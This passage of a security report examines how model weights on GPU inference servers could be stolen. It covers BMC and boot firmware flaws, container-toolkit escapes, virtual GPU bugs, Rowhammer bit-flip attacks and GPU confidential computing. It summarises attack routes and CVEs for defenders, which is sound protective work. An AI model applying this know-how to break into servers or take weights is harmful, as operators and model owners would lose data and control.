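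These benefits depend on somebody reading the code, and few people have the skill and time to read a GPU driver. The AMD bugs that Jung and colleagues triggered with two or three system calls were in the public code of one of the most widely used operating system kernels. The vendor or other researchers independently found one of the three bugs at about the same time, which suggests that some review happens. Automated reading is also unreliable. When Zou and colleagues tried KernelGPT, an earlier tool that uses a language model to analyse driver source, its output for Nvidia's driver lacked more than 60 data structures and type definitions. They suspected this was because the code was too specialised and poorly documented.

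Attackers can read the code too, and they need only one flaw, while defenders have to find and fix as many as they can. A public fix also reveals the flaw to attackers before every operator has installed it. Searching for flaws costs little. Zou and colleagues spent about $1,200 on language models to describe all four libraries, and they estimate that newer models would cut this to $200. Keeping the source secret would not have stopped them, because their descriptions came from public documentation, but it would have made the bugs harder to understand.

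The published bug counts don't show that AMD's stack has fewer flaws than Nvidia's, but AMD's openness gives operators more ways to reduce their risk. A company that builds ROCm itself, pays people to examine it and installs fixes quickly has less need to trust AMD's libraries than a CUDA customer has to trust Nvidia's. A company that installs AMD's ready-made packages benefits from other people's reviews but otherwise has to trust AMD much as a CUDA customer trusts Nvidia.

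Neither company can extend this work to the firmware. Even if the open driver on an AMD GPU writes every page-table entry correctly, closed scheduling firmware still controls which process runs with which page tables.

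## Host firmware, management controllers and the host operating system

The server that hosts an accelerator has its own firmware, network hardware and operating system. Without confidential computing, most of these parts can access memory that holds plaintext weights, even though they do none of the model's arithmetic. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is especially exposed because it has its own network connection and keeps running when the server is off.

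### Routes to the weights

| Component | Route to the weights | Does the IOMMU block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware | Starts an altered operating system or driver | No |
| System management mode | Reads host memory, and device memory over the PCIe bus | No |
| Management controller | Uses the console, replaces boot firmware or, on some servers, reads host memory by DMA | Only the DMA |
| Network card | Reads host memory or device memory by DMA | Partly |
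| PCIe switch or network switch | Copies or forges traffic | Mostly not |
| Host kernel | Reads any process's memory or replaces the kernel driver | No |

Boot firmware, often called UEFI or BIOS, prepares the processor and memory and then starts the operating system. An attacker who rewrites it can make it start a kernel with an altered accelerator driver that copies the weights once the serving process has loaded them. Reinstalling the operating system does not remove the altered firmware. Binarly (2026) lists two groups of flaws in genuine boot firmware: LogoFAIL from 2023, with severity scores up to 8.2 out of 10, and PixieFail from 2024, with scores up to 8.3. PixieFail affects the code that starts a server over a network, a method many data centres use.

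Part of the boot firmware remains active after boot and runs in system management mode. A special interrupt pauses the operating system while the processor runs this firmware, which the operating system cannot read. The firmware can read ordinary host memory and the window that the accelerator exposes on the PCIe bus. An attacker who controls the host kernel can already read both, so a flaw in this firmware mainly lets them hide malicious code from the operating system and, on some servers, rewrite the boot firmware.

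A network card has its own processor and firmware. Many inference nodes let the card read accelerator memory directly, which avoids a copy through host memory. Malicious card firmware could therefore read weights and send them out without involving the host processor. Servers in a cluster also use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one server read memory that a program on another server has opened to it. Ordinary RDMA has no encryption or authentication, so a compromised network switch could in principle forge a request to read that memory.

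### What the IOMMU blocks

The IOMMU checks each address a device uses for DMA against a set of tables. If the tables let a network card access only a 64 MB buffer in a server with 2 TB of memory, the card's firmware can't read the rest of host memory.

The IOMMU does not check the processor's own memory accesses, so it cannot stop a malicious kernel or code in system management mode. It also cannot protect data in a buffer that a device is allowed to use. A PCIe switch can sometimes pass data directly between the devices below it, bypassing the IOMMU, which sits in the server's processor. A PCIe feature called Access Control Services can force this traffic through the IOMMU, but operators often turn it off to speed up transfers between GPUs and network cards.

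Flaws in the processor platform can also weaken the IOMMU. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3023, February 2026* (2026) covers vulnerabilities in AMD's EPYC platforms that affect the IOMMU and the protection of confidential virtual machines. AMD rated at least three of them high severity, and they affect the BIOS on four generations of Supermicro boards.

### How a management controller reaches the host

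A baseboard management controller (BMC) usually runs Linux from its own flash storage. Its administrator can operate the server's keyboard and screen remotely, start the server from a chosen disk image, and update firmware. An attacker who takes over the BMC can do the same. Restarting the server clears the weights from device memory, so the attacker would usually alter the system and wait for the server to load the model again. Measured boot can counter this if the key management system checks the measurements before releasing keys.

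Some controllers can also read host memory while the server runs. Moore (2026) reports in *Lights Out* that HPE's older iLO 4 controller has a 16 MB window onto host memory, which researchers used in 2019 to recover encryption keys from a server locked by the NotPetya malware. On the ASPEED controller chips in Supermicro's servers, memory access is harder to obtain, and the IOMMU can block it. But the controller can still read a virtual machine's memory if the hypervisor's IOMMU tables allow it.

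Attacks can also go from the host to the BMC. On many servers, an administrator of the host can reconfigure or reflash the BMC without a BMC password. This is dangerous when a provider rents out whole servers, because each customer gets administrator rights on the host. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* describes the firm's 2019 demonstration that malicious BMC firmware could stay on a server from one customer to the next. A company that rented such a server for inference could load its weights onto a machine that an earlier customer had compromised.

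A thief could also copy the weights out through the controller's separate network port. These ports typically run at 1 gigabit per second, so copying a 1 TB model through one would take at least 2.2 hours. An output limit like the one RAND recommends therefore has to cover the management network too.

### Nvidia's research on controller firmware

Nvidia's offensive security team analysed BMC firmware from AMI, whose test key caused the PKfail problem, and presented the work at the DEF CON security conference in 2023. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the team, without source code, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. One flaw let an attacker run code on the controller before logging in. The firmware also lacked standard defences, such as random placement of code in memory, that would have made this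 flaw harder to exploit.

The team then moved from the controller to the host, using the remote console to change the boot settings and get a command line without a password. Secure Boot was off on this machine, but they confirmed that they could disable it by writing to the host's flash chip from the controller. They did not report stealing model weights, but an attacker who replaced the kernel driver this way on an inference node could read the weights after the next boot.

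AMI fixed the flaws and coordinated updates with its customers. Nvidia, whose DGX H100 servers rely on BMCs, published its own vulnerability notices at the same time so that its customers would not have to wait for AMI's.

### The AMI MegaRAC authentication flaw

Eclypsium found another flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, CVE-2024-54085, and disclosed it on 11 March 2025. The controller trusted certain requests because they appeared to come from its own host. A remote attacker could imitate these requests and gain full administrative access without a password. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* gives the flaw's severity as 10.0, the maximum.

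AMI released patches in March, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild*, and server makers then had to include them in their own updates. HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo products were confirmed as affected. SecurityWeek also lists Nvidia as a user of AMI's controllers, but not as a maker of products confirmed to be affected.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June, 106 days after the disclosure. Eclypsium says it was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. Federal agencies had until 16 July to apply a fix or stop using the product, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. No public account appears to link the attacks to accelerator servers.

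### Supermicro's three attempts at a repair

Supermicro's BMCs check a signature before installing new firmware. The check relied on a table inside the uploaded image for which parts the signature covered. An attacker could alter this table so that the check passed even though the controller would run code other than what was signed. Nvidia found the flaw, and Binarly then found that the fixes were incomplete.

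| Date | Flaws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | Supermicro releases the first repair |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937, CVE-2025-6198 | Binarly discloses a way around the first repair and a similar flaw on other boards |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006, CVE-2025-12007 | Supermicro repairs two further bypasses |

Ivanov (2025) showed in *Broken Trust* that CVE-2025-6198 also bypassed the controller's root of trust on an X13 board. The root of trust checked only the bootloader at startup, so the altered kernel ran. Malicious firmware installed this way can survive restarts and give the attacker lasting control of the BMC and the server.

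Supermicro rates the severity of the two January 2026 flaws at 7.2 and says it knows of no malicious use. They score lower than the AMI flaw because an attacker must already have administrator access to the controller. CVE-2025-12006 mainly affects X11 and X12 boards, while CVE-2025-12007 mainly affects X13, X14, H13 and H14 boards. The fixed firmware versions include 01.08.08 for most affected X12 boards and 01.06.10 for most X13 boards.

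In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) confirmed that the final repair blocked the known attacks and the installation of older firmware. But he was still concerned that Supermicro had not changed its signing keys and that, on the X13 board, the new checks ran in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the protected environment that had run the earlier ones. An attacker with full control of that operating system might therefore bypass the new checks.

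### New flaws in 2026

Moore, a co-founder of the security company runZero, reported 123 confirmed flaws in management controllers and similar devices in August 2026. He rated nine critical and 14 high. Most require a valid login, but he found four attack chains that don't. The final step, from controller firmware to the host, was the hardest. Kerner, in *Out of band, out of mind*, reported that the flaws were largely unpatched and that some affected devices manage a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware.

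Moore also scanned devices on the public internet and inside companies' networks. With the new flaws included, an attacker could break into 22.9 percent of the public devices and 29.2 percent of the internal ones without credentials, up from 2.0 and 8.3 percent. These samples cover all kinds of servers, and the public one includes decoys, so the percentages do not apply directly to accelerator fleets.

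Open-source firmware has had these problems too. In *Lights Out*, todb (2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, a shared open-source project, that let attackers bypass authentication and gain higher privileges. TechSpot lists Nvidia systems derived from OpenBMC among the affected products. Moore advises operators to disable IPMI, an old management protocol, and the host's unauthenticated channel to the BMC. He also recommends a unique username and password for each controller, a dedicated management port, and, where possible, a separate network segment for each device.

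### Hardening the host operating system

| Measure | Adversary it hinders | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal image | Outsider looking for vulnerable programs or useful tools | Flaws in the kernel, kernel driver and serving process |
| No interactive login | Outsider with stolen credentials; employee without the right to install software | The system that installs new images; the BMC's console |
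| Signed modules | Outsider or employee with administrator rights on the host | Flaws in drivers with valid signatures |
| Lockdown mode | Outsider or employee with administrator rights on the host | Ordinary tools for reading another process's memory |
| Prompt kernel updates | Outsider or co-tenant using a known flaw | Flaws that nobody has reported |

A minimal image contains only the programs the node needs. Without interactive login, staff change a node by installing a new image, which colleagues can review, instead of typing commands on it. AWS's Nitro hosts, for example, have no operator login.

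With module signing, the Linux kernel loads a driver only if it is signed with a key the kernel trusts. An operator who compiles Nvidia's open modules therefore has to sign them. The private key must stay off the inference node, or an attacker with administrator rights could sign an altered driver.

Linux's lockdown mode has two levels. "Integrity" stops an administrator from changing the running kernel and from directly opening the memory windows of PCIe devices, including the accelerator's. "Confidentiality" also blocks several ways to read kernel memory. Neither stops an administrator from reading the serving process's memory with a debugger, but a separate setting can.

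These measures depend on the boot process. An attacker who disables Secure Boot through the BMC can start a kernel without lockdown or signature checks, and a rogue cloud operator can install an image that lacks them. The measures also give little protection against someone with physical access or a malicious hardware vendor.

### How quickly operators patch

No operator of a large accelerator fleet appears to have published its patching times for 2026. The closest evidence is about how well operators maintain BMCs in general. In May, the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs on the public internet, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). Because of a weakness in IPMI that researchers publicised in 2013, about two-thirds disclosed password hashes that let an attacker test guesses offline. The weakness is part of the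 specification and has no patch, so operators have to isolate the controllers or disable IPMI.

According to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026), Lava tested two controllers at a US company that rents out GPU servers. Both had passwords in Supermicro's factory format of ten capital letters, and eight GPUs could try every such password in about an hour. Both servers used X13DEM boards, which are on Supermicro's list for the January 2026 repair. An attacker who recovered an administrator password would have the access needed to exploit the flaw on an unpatched board. The provider closed the exposure after Lava reported it. Two controllers at one company are weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

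Moore found 694 HPE controllers that still had their factory password. Of these, 269 ran the last firmware HPE released for iLO 4, so their operators had installed updates without changing the password. Most of these machines were older blade servers, so they are weak evidence about GPU nodes.

Official deadlines show how urgent authorities consider a flaw, but not how private operators respond to it. CISA gave federal agencies three weeks to deal with the AMI flaw, and EGI allowed eight days for the Nvidia driver flaw. runZero says a newer CISA directive, BOD 26-04, introduces three-day remediation deadlines.

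An operator also has to take nodes out of service for many updates. If a company updates 2 percent of its fleet at a time and each batch takes an hour, updating the whole fleet takes 50 hours, not counting tests beforehand. BMC updates can take longer because some Supermicro boards need a transitional firmware version first. Even an operator that installs every fix immediately must wait for the vendor to produce it, and Supermicro took about a year after its first repair to produce a working fix.

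## Ways of giving a workload a GPU, and what each trusts the host to do

A data centre can give a customer's program a GPU in five main ways. In each, some software must run the kernel driver and decide which device memory the program may use. If that software belongs to the host, the secrecy of the weights depends on the host's kernel and on everyone who can alter it. The five ways also differ in how they separate tenants, the customers who use the same machine at the same time or one after another.

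The terminology is confusing, especially for Nvidia hardware. *GPU Virtualization with VFIO, NVIDIA AI Enterprise, and AMD SR-IOV*, a guide from the GPU rental company CloudRift, calls Nvidia's documentation on the subject "a maze" because the terms overlap and change between driver generations.

### The five arrangements

On bare metal, the tenant gets the whole server and installs its own operating system. The tenant's kernel driver maps device memory, and nobody else's programs run on the machine. The tenant still has to trust the server's firmware and the BMC, which usually stays under the provider's control.

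Containers are groups of processes that have their own view of the file system and network but share the host's kernel, including a single GPU driver. On Nvidia hardware, the Nvidia Container Toolkit gives each new container the device files and driver libraries it needs. Containers that share a GPU can take turns on it or run at the same time through Nvidia's Multi-Process Service. In both cases, the GPU's page tables keep their memory separate.

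With passthrough, a virtual machine gets a whole GPU and runs the kernel driver itself. The hypervisor programs the IOMMU so the GPU can reach only that virtual machine's memory, and resets the GPU between tenants. In servers whose GPUs communicate through Nvidia's switch chips, software outside the tenants' virtual machines must also configure the switches so one tenant's GPUs can't read the memory of another tenant's GPUs.

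An operator can keep some GPUs for the host's own programs and pass the rest to tenants' virtual machines. CloudRift says this works with Nvidia's open kernel modules and gives language model inference as an example host workload. Running inference on the host would be a poor choice for valuable weights, because a tenant who escaped from a virtual machine would reach the system that holds them.

A virtual GPU lets several virtual machines share one GPU through software on the host. Nvidia's Virtual GPU Manager, for example, divides the device memory among the virtual machines and can schedule them to take turns on the compute cores. Each virtual machine runs its own driver, but the manager controls which physical memory that driver can use.

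Hardware partitions move part of this separation into the chip, though a driver on the host still creates them. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature (MIG) splits a GPU into up to seven instances, each with its own compute cores and its own share of the cache and device memory. SR-IOV is a PCIe standard that makes one device appear as several "virtual functions", which a hypervisor can assign to different virtual machines. Each virtual machine then has its own memory space, interrupts and DMA streams, as AMD's *Getting started with Virtualization* explains, so the hypervisor rarely has to handle its data. SR-IOV divides only the GPU's connection to the server, and the vendor decides how to divide the compute cores and memory behind it.

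| Arrangement | Who runs the kernel driver | Who can map device memory | What isolates tenants | What to clear between tenants | What an escape exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | Tenant | Tenant's kernel | Only one tenant at a time | All memory, drives and firmware, and settings stored on the GPU | Later tenants, through altered firmware |
| Containers | Host | Host kernel | Host kernel and driver; GPU page tables on a shared GPU | Device memory, on-chip memory, host memory and files | Every container on the server |
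| Passthrough | Guest | Guest kernel; hypervisor and host over the bus | Hypervisor and IOMMU | Device memory, GPU settings, the guest's host memory | Every virtual machine on the server, and its GPUs |
| Virtual GPU | Host's manager, plus a driver in each guest | Host's manager | Manager and hypervisor | The guest's share of device memory; on-chip memory at each switch | Every tenant of that GPU, and probably the server |
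| Hardware partition | Host creates partitions; host or guest uses them | Host driver, and a guest within its partition | Chip, device firmware and host driver | The partition's memory and caches | Other partitions; the whole server if the host driver fails |

Only small models fit in a fraction of a GPU. The smallest MIG partition of an 80 GB H100 has about 10 GB of memory, enough for at most 20 billion parameters at 4 bits each. A trillion-parameter model would need fifty such partitions, so a company serving one would use whole GPUs and normally whole servers. For the largest models, the main danger from a co-tenant is therefore an escape through the host rather than through a shared GPU.

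### Escapes from containers

The cloud security company Wiz set out to learn whether a shared GPU could expose other customers' models, but put that work aside when it saw how many ways the Nvidia Container Toolkit might offer to escape a container. Parts of the toolkit run with root privileges on the host and process container images that a tenant may have created.

In September 2024, Wiz found a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132. The toolkit checked a resource and used it a moment later, so a malicious container could change it in between. An attacker could then reach the host's file system and run code on the host. The flaw affected versions up to 1.16.1, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024). Wiz's *CVE-2024-0132* recommends version 1.16.2, which contains Nvidia's fix.

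NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) disclosed another race of the same type in February 2025. In April, the security company Trend Micro reported that the original fix was incomplete.

Wiz then found CVE-2025-23266, which had a different cause. While a container was starting, a helper program with root privileges on the host accepted settings from the container's image. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that a three-line build file was enough to take over the host. Nvidia disclosed the flaw on 15 July 2025, 59 days after receiving the report, and fixed it in version 1.17.8. Operators who couldn't upgrade immediately could disable the helper.

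Another race condition followed in July 2026, according to Red Hat's *Bug 2496027 (CVE-2026-24260)* (2026). It affected versions up to 1.19.0, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.1 as the fixed version. The toolkit has had at least four serious flaws in 22 months, three of them race conditions.

All four are in host software, so they matter as much for an H100 with HBM as for a workstation card. On a server that several customers share, an attacker with root access could read the weights in every other container. Wiz had earlier used similar container escapes to reach customers' data at the cloud services Replicate and DigitalOcean. Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualisation, between customers.

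A company that runs only its own containers is less exposed, because an attacker would first have to get a malicious image onto its servers. Wiz says an attacker could do this by tampering with an image repository or tricking a developer. Neither method requires the server to be reachable from the internet.

### Flaws in virtual GPU managers and partitions

Virtual machines are a stronger barrier than containers, but with a virtual GPU, tenants again depend on a large privileged program to keep them apart. In May 2026, Nvidia released driver updates for 14 flaws, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The worst, CVE-2026-24187 (severity 8.8), was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. An attacker might have used it to run code or steal data. Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities*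 (2026) lists it among the flaws that affected the Virtual GPU Manager.

Two of that month's flaws were in the manager itself. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* describes another use-after-free that might allow code execution. GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, describes CVE-2026-24201 as a memory access outside the intended bounds that might disclose information. Nvidia fixed both in newer releases. If a guest can trigger such a flaw, the guest's owner might read other tenants' device memory on the same GPU. None of these descriptions reports that anyone has done so.

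The manager also inherits bugs from the ordinary driver. GCVE records a use-after-free in Nvidia's Linux display driver that affected the manager on XenServer, VMware vSphere, Red Hat's KVM and Ubuntu, so switching from one of these to another would not have avoided it.

Hardware partitions depend on host software too. Cybersecurity Help describes CVE-2026-24197, a mistake in how Nvidia's software initialised MIG partitions. A local user could cause data corruption or a hang while the host was changing the partitions. The flaw affected resources that route memory traffic and help keep partitions separate, but its listed effect is denial of service, not disclosure. Nvidia has issued an update.

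The chip's own separation is also incomplete. Zhang and colleagues showed in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023) that MIG instances shared a cache of address translations, which two cooperating programs in different instances could use to pass data to each other. This channel doesn't let one tenant read another's weights, but an attacker who has already broken into a serving process could use it to leak data to a neighbouring instance without going through the network.

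### AMD's open virtualisation driver

AMD's virtualisation system, MxGPU, uses SR-IOV. A driver on the host controls the physical GPU, and each virtual machine runs the ordinary ROCm driver on its virtual function. AMD supports this on its Instinct accelerators from the MI210X to the MI355X, all of which use HBM.

In 2025 AMD published the source code of GIM, its host driver for Linux (Tom's Hardware, *AMD releases open-source GIM driver aimed at GPU virtualization*). According to AMD's *GIM*, the driver configures the virtual functions, schedules the GPU when it switches between virtual machines, detects hangs and resets individual virtual functions. A flaw in any of these tasks could break the separation between tenants. An operator can read and rebuild this code, whereas most of Nvidia's Virtual GPU Manager is closed.

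The first open release supported only the MI300X, with one virtual function per GPU. This resembles passthrough in that no two tenants share a GPU, but AMD's host driver keeps control of the physical device.

AMD's *GIM 8.0.0.K Release Note* also lists a known fault in which the management function that should clear a virtual machine's share of device memory did not clear it. On an MI300X, this could have left up to 192 GB of the previous tenant's data, including any model weights, in memory for the next tenant. The driver inside the virtual machine normally wipes the memory that compute programs release, so the fault would matter most after a virtual machine crashed or the host forced it to shut down. An operator should test that the wipe works on the release it runs.

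The published code doesn't cover every AMD server. On VMware's ESXi hypervisor, the MI350X and MI355X use a separate host driver called DVX, which AMD (2026) describes in a dedicated guide.

### Uncleared memory on the compute cores

Tenants who take turns on the same compute cores also share each core's small local memory, which a wipe of device memory doesn't clear. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) tested whether GPUs clear it between programs. One program filled the local memory with known values, and another program, in a different process, then read that memory. If the second program found the known values, the GPU had failed to isolate the two processes.

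The researchers found leaks on GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, but not on the Nvidia GPUs they tested. On AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT, the attacker could recover about 5.5 MB each time a GPU program ran. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this added up to about 181 MB per query, enough to reconstruct the model's answer. Earlier academic work had found that Nvidia GPUs also leaked local memory, and that they leaked data across virtual machines.

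AMD responded with a mode that stops processes from running side by side and clears this memory between them, but an administrator has to turn it on. Using HBM doesn't affect this leak, because the local memory is on the chip. The demonstration recovered answers, but the leak could in principle also expose pieces of the weights. A tenant who has the GPU to themselves is safe from it while their program is running, and the provider can clear the local memory before the next tenant arrives.

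### Bit flips in GPU memory

Rowhammer attacks exploit a physical weakness in DRAM, the type of memory that includes both the GDDR6 on workstation GPUs and the HBM on data-centre accelerators. DRAM stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Repeatedly accessing one row in quick succession drains charge from the rows beside it, and a bit there may flip before the memory refreshes it. An attacker can therefore change data that their program has no permission to access.

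*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on an Nvidia GPU, an RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. Flipping bits in another user's model reduced its accuracy from 80 percent to less than 1 percent, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attack damaged the weights but didn't reveal them.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used bit flips to corrupt the GPU's page tables. This gave an ordinary program access to all of the device memory, from which they read a language model's weights. They also gained root on the host with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU allows the GPU to write to part of host memory, and they used the GPU to change the kernel driver's data there, which the driver trusted.

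| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | Most serious result | Works with ECC on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | Ruins a model's accuracy | No |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | Root on the host, with the IOMMU off | No |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | Reads other programs' weights; root on the host, even with the IOMMU on | No |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | Root on the host, with the IOMMU off | No |
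| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | Root on the host, even with the IOMMU on | Yes |

The figures come from Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), whose *GPUThor* is the latest of these attacks. They claim it causes up to 500 times as many bit flips as GDDRHammer, but that compares GPUThor on the A5000 with GDDRHammer on the A6000, a less vulnerable card. On the same card, GPUThor causes about 150 times as many.

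The last column of the table refers to error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the memory detect and repair errors. GPUThor assumes that these workstation cards store one byte of code for every 16 bytes of data. The code can correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flipped bits can look like a single error in a different place, and the GPU then changes a correct bit and passes on the wrong data without warning. In a sample of memory from four Nvidia cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), GPUThor reports 387 places with two flipped bits and 2 places with three.

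They then attacked an A6000 with ECC on. About once an hour they caused an error that the GPU could detect but not correct, and each one stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. A triple flip gave them root access on the host even with the IOMMU on. Double flips also worked, but only with the IOMMU off. They worked because the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop a program after detecting one. Preparing the attack on a particular card took about four days, and carrying it out took less than two minutes.

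#### Repairs and data-centre chips

Nvidia cannot fully repair this with a driver update. After GPUHammer, it advised customers to turn on ECC, which runs automatically inside the memory chips on some newer cards, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. For GPUThor, it also recommends a properly configured IOMMU, monitoring for memory errors, and data-centre products where security matters most, according to an August summary by OSG (2026), a US research computing consortium. The GPUBreach researchers still saw two cloud providers offering A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default, perhaps because ECC can slow these cards by up to 10 percent.

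No published attack of this kind works on a GPU with HBM, the memory in the accelerators that serve large models, but the evidence that such GPUs are safe is weak. Lin, Qu and colleagues tested 1 GB of memory on one HBM card, Nvidia's A30 with HBM2, and saw no bit flips. Their method was designed around the defences in GDDR6, and it also failed on several newer GDDR6 cards. HBM2 isn't immune, because Olgun and colleagues had already flipped bits in HBM2 chips outside a GPU in *An experimental analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM chips* (2023). HBM3 has error correction inside the memory chip, but other researchers have flipped bits in DDR5 memory despite a similar feature.

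Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can also confine a memory error to the program that hit it, which would reduce the crashes. This confinement would not stop an attack using triple flips, if someone found a way to cause them in HBM.

All of these attacks require running a program on the GPU. A co-tenant on a shared GPU can do this, and so can an outsider who has broken into another program on the node. Passthrough limits the damage because the kernel driver that GPUBreach corrupted would be inside the attacker's own virtual machine, so the attacker would also have to get past the hypervisor.

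### Bare metal rented in turn

A bare-metal server has no co-tenants, but its previous customer had full control of it. In 2019, Eclypsium demonstrated that a change to BMC firmware could survive the handover to the next customer. The boot firmware and the firmware on the network cards and drives are also rewritable. The previous tenant might also have changed the GPU's persistent settings. The GPU checks firmware signatures, so a tenant without a signing key could at most install an older genuine release. A network card or BMC with weaker checks would be an easier target.

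Memory damage can also outlast a tenant. When an Nvidia GPU detects an uncorrectable error, it permanently replaces the affected row with a spare, and the A6000 has eight spares in each bank of memory. GPUThor used up all the spares in one bank within 18 hours. After that, weak rows stayed in use through resets and restarts, at locations the attacker knew. Someone who later rented the same card could exploit them without repeating the search. The GPU sets a flag when it runs out of spares, so a provider can check for this between tenants.

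A careful provider would do the following before each handover:

- cut the power, then wipe the drives and device memory
- rewrite every component's firmware through a path that the last tenant couldn't control
- restore the GPU's settings and check its record of memory errors
- compare firmware measurements with known values

The new tenant can verify only part of this, because attestation can cover the GPU's firmware and the boot firmware but often leaves out the network card and drives. A long lease helps by reducing the number of handovers, from 52 a year with weekly rentals to one with a yearly rental.

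### Which arrangement to choose

A developer that serves a model on its own machines should generally use bare metal, with whole GPUs and nobody else's code on the node, because this keeps the hypervisor and the virtual GPU manager out of the trusted base. Containers are still convenient for packaging the serving software, if the developer builds all the images and doesn't rely on containers to protect the weights. A reasonable argument for adding a hypervisor anyway is that an attacker who takes over the virtual machine can't switch off an output limit that the host enforces, but the developer can get the same benefit by putting the limit on a separate network device.

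In a rented cloud, the best default is to pass every GPU in a server through to a single virtual machine. No other customer then runs on the server, which also meets RAND's requirement for SL3. Earlier customers who used virtual machines also had no direct access to the host's firmware. In exchange, the developer has to trust the hypervisor, so a small one such as AWS's Nitro hypervisor is preferable. Encrypted passthrough, a form of confidential computing, can also reduce what the host can read.

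Rented bare metal makes sense for a developer that leases servers for a long time and can check their firmware on arrival. The developer doesn't have to trust a hypervisor, but must still trust the provider, who controls the BMC and has physical access. Virtual GPUs and partitions are reasonable for small models whose loss would do little harm. A container on a server that also runs other customers' containers is unsuitable for serving valuable weights.

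## How GPU confidential computing removes the host from the trusted base

With ordinary passthrough, a virtual machine has a GPU to itself, but the hypervisor and host operating system can still read the virtual machine's memory, and can read the GPU's memory over the PCIe bus. GPU confidential computing blocks both kinds of access. The server's processor encrypts and isolates the virtual machine, the GPU prevents outside access to most of its own memory, and the processor and GPU encrypt the data they exchange. The technique protects secrecy and integrity but not availability, so the operator can still shut the server down.

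Nvidia introduced the first commercial version of GPU confidential computing with its Hopper generation. It works only with a confidential virtual machine, which the server's CPU creates using Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's SEV-SNP.

### The two halves of the protected domain

The processor encrypts each confidential virtual machine's memory with a separate temporary key and stops the host from accessing the virtual machine's private pages. It also stops devices from accessing those pages by DMA, so anything the virtual machine sends to the GPU must pass through a staging buffer in shared memory, which the host can read.

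Confidential mode turns most of the GPU's memory into a "compute protected region". Once a compute engine has accessed this region, the GPU stops it from accessing any memory outside it. The copy engines can move data out, but their hardware encrypts it first. Nvidia adapted this idea from a feature of earlier GPUs that kept decrypted films from leaking out of video memory.

A firewall on the PCIe bus blocks the host's access to the protected region and to most of the GPU's control registers. The GPU also turns off its performance counters because they could reveal what a program is doing.

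### From reset to readable weights

The steps below combine what Gu and colleagues observed on an H100 with the key-release procedure in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*:

1. The operator sets the GPU to confidential mode and resets it, which wipes its memory.
2. The host starts the confidential virtual machine. The processor measures its initial contents, and later boot stages add their own measurements.
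3. Nvidia's kernel driver, inside the virtual machine, opens an SPDM session with the GPU's resource-management processor, the GSP. They agree on a master secret and derive all their other keys from it.
4. An agent in the virtual machine collects signed reports from the processor and the GPU and sends them to a key broker, a service that holds the weights' decryption key for the model owner.
5. The broker has a verification service compare the reports with reference values. This service can pass the GPU's report on to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
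6. If the reports pass, the broker releases the key to the virtual machine. Software in the virtual machine also marks the GPU as ready, and until then the driver accepts no work.
7. The serving process decrypts the weights in private memory. CUDA encrypts them again with a session key and puts them in the staging buffer, and a copy engine decrypts them into the protected region.

The session in step 3 produces 44 keys: six for the GSP, six for the security processor SEC2, and four for each of eight logical copy engines.

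6 + 6 + (8 × 4) = 44

Each copy engine has separate keys for each direction of transfer, and separate keys for the kernel and for ordinary programs. A counter changes with every message, so an old message that the host replays fails the integrity check.

The processor and the GPU sign separate reports, and the verifier must be sure that both come from the same virtual machine. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the security firm CENSUS, describes a test on Google Cloud, where Intel's service for checking both reports together did not work at the time. CENSUS instead had the virtual machine generate a certificate and include its hash in the processor's report. The client then requested the GPU's attestation over a connection secured with that certificate, which confirmed that it was still connected to the virtual machine it had just verified.

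### What leaves the trusted base and what enters it

| Component | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Leaves | Sees only encrypted data and some metadata |
| Host operating system and its administrators | Leaves | Same |
| Boot firmware, system management mode and BMC | Mostly leaves | Can't read private memory, but deliver the processor's microcode updates |
| PCIe switches and other devices | Leaves | Carry or reach only encrypted data |
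| Guest kernel and Nvidia kernel driver | Stays | Handle plaintext and session keys |
| CUDA and the serving process | Stays | Same |
| GPU hardware and firmware | Stays | Hold the plaintext weights |
| Processor vendor's isolation code and attestation keys | Enters | Keep the host out and vouch for the virtual machine |
| Virtual machine's start-up firmware | Enters | Runs before the guest kernel |
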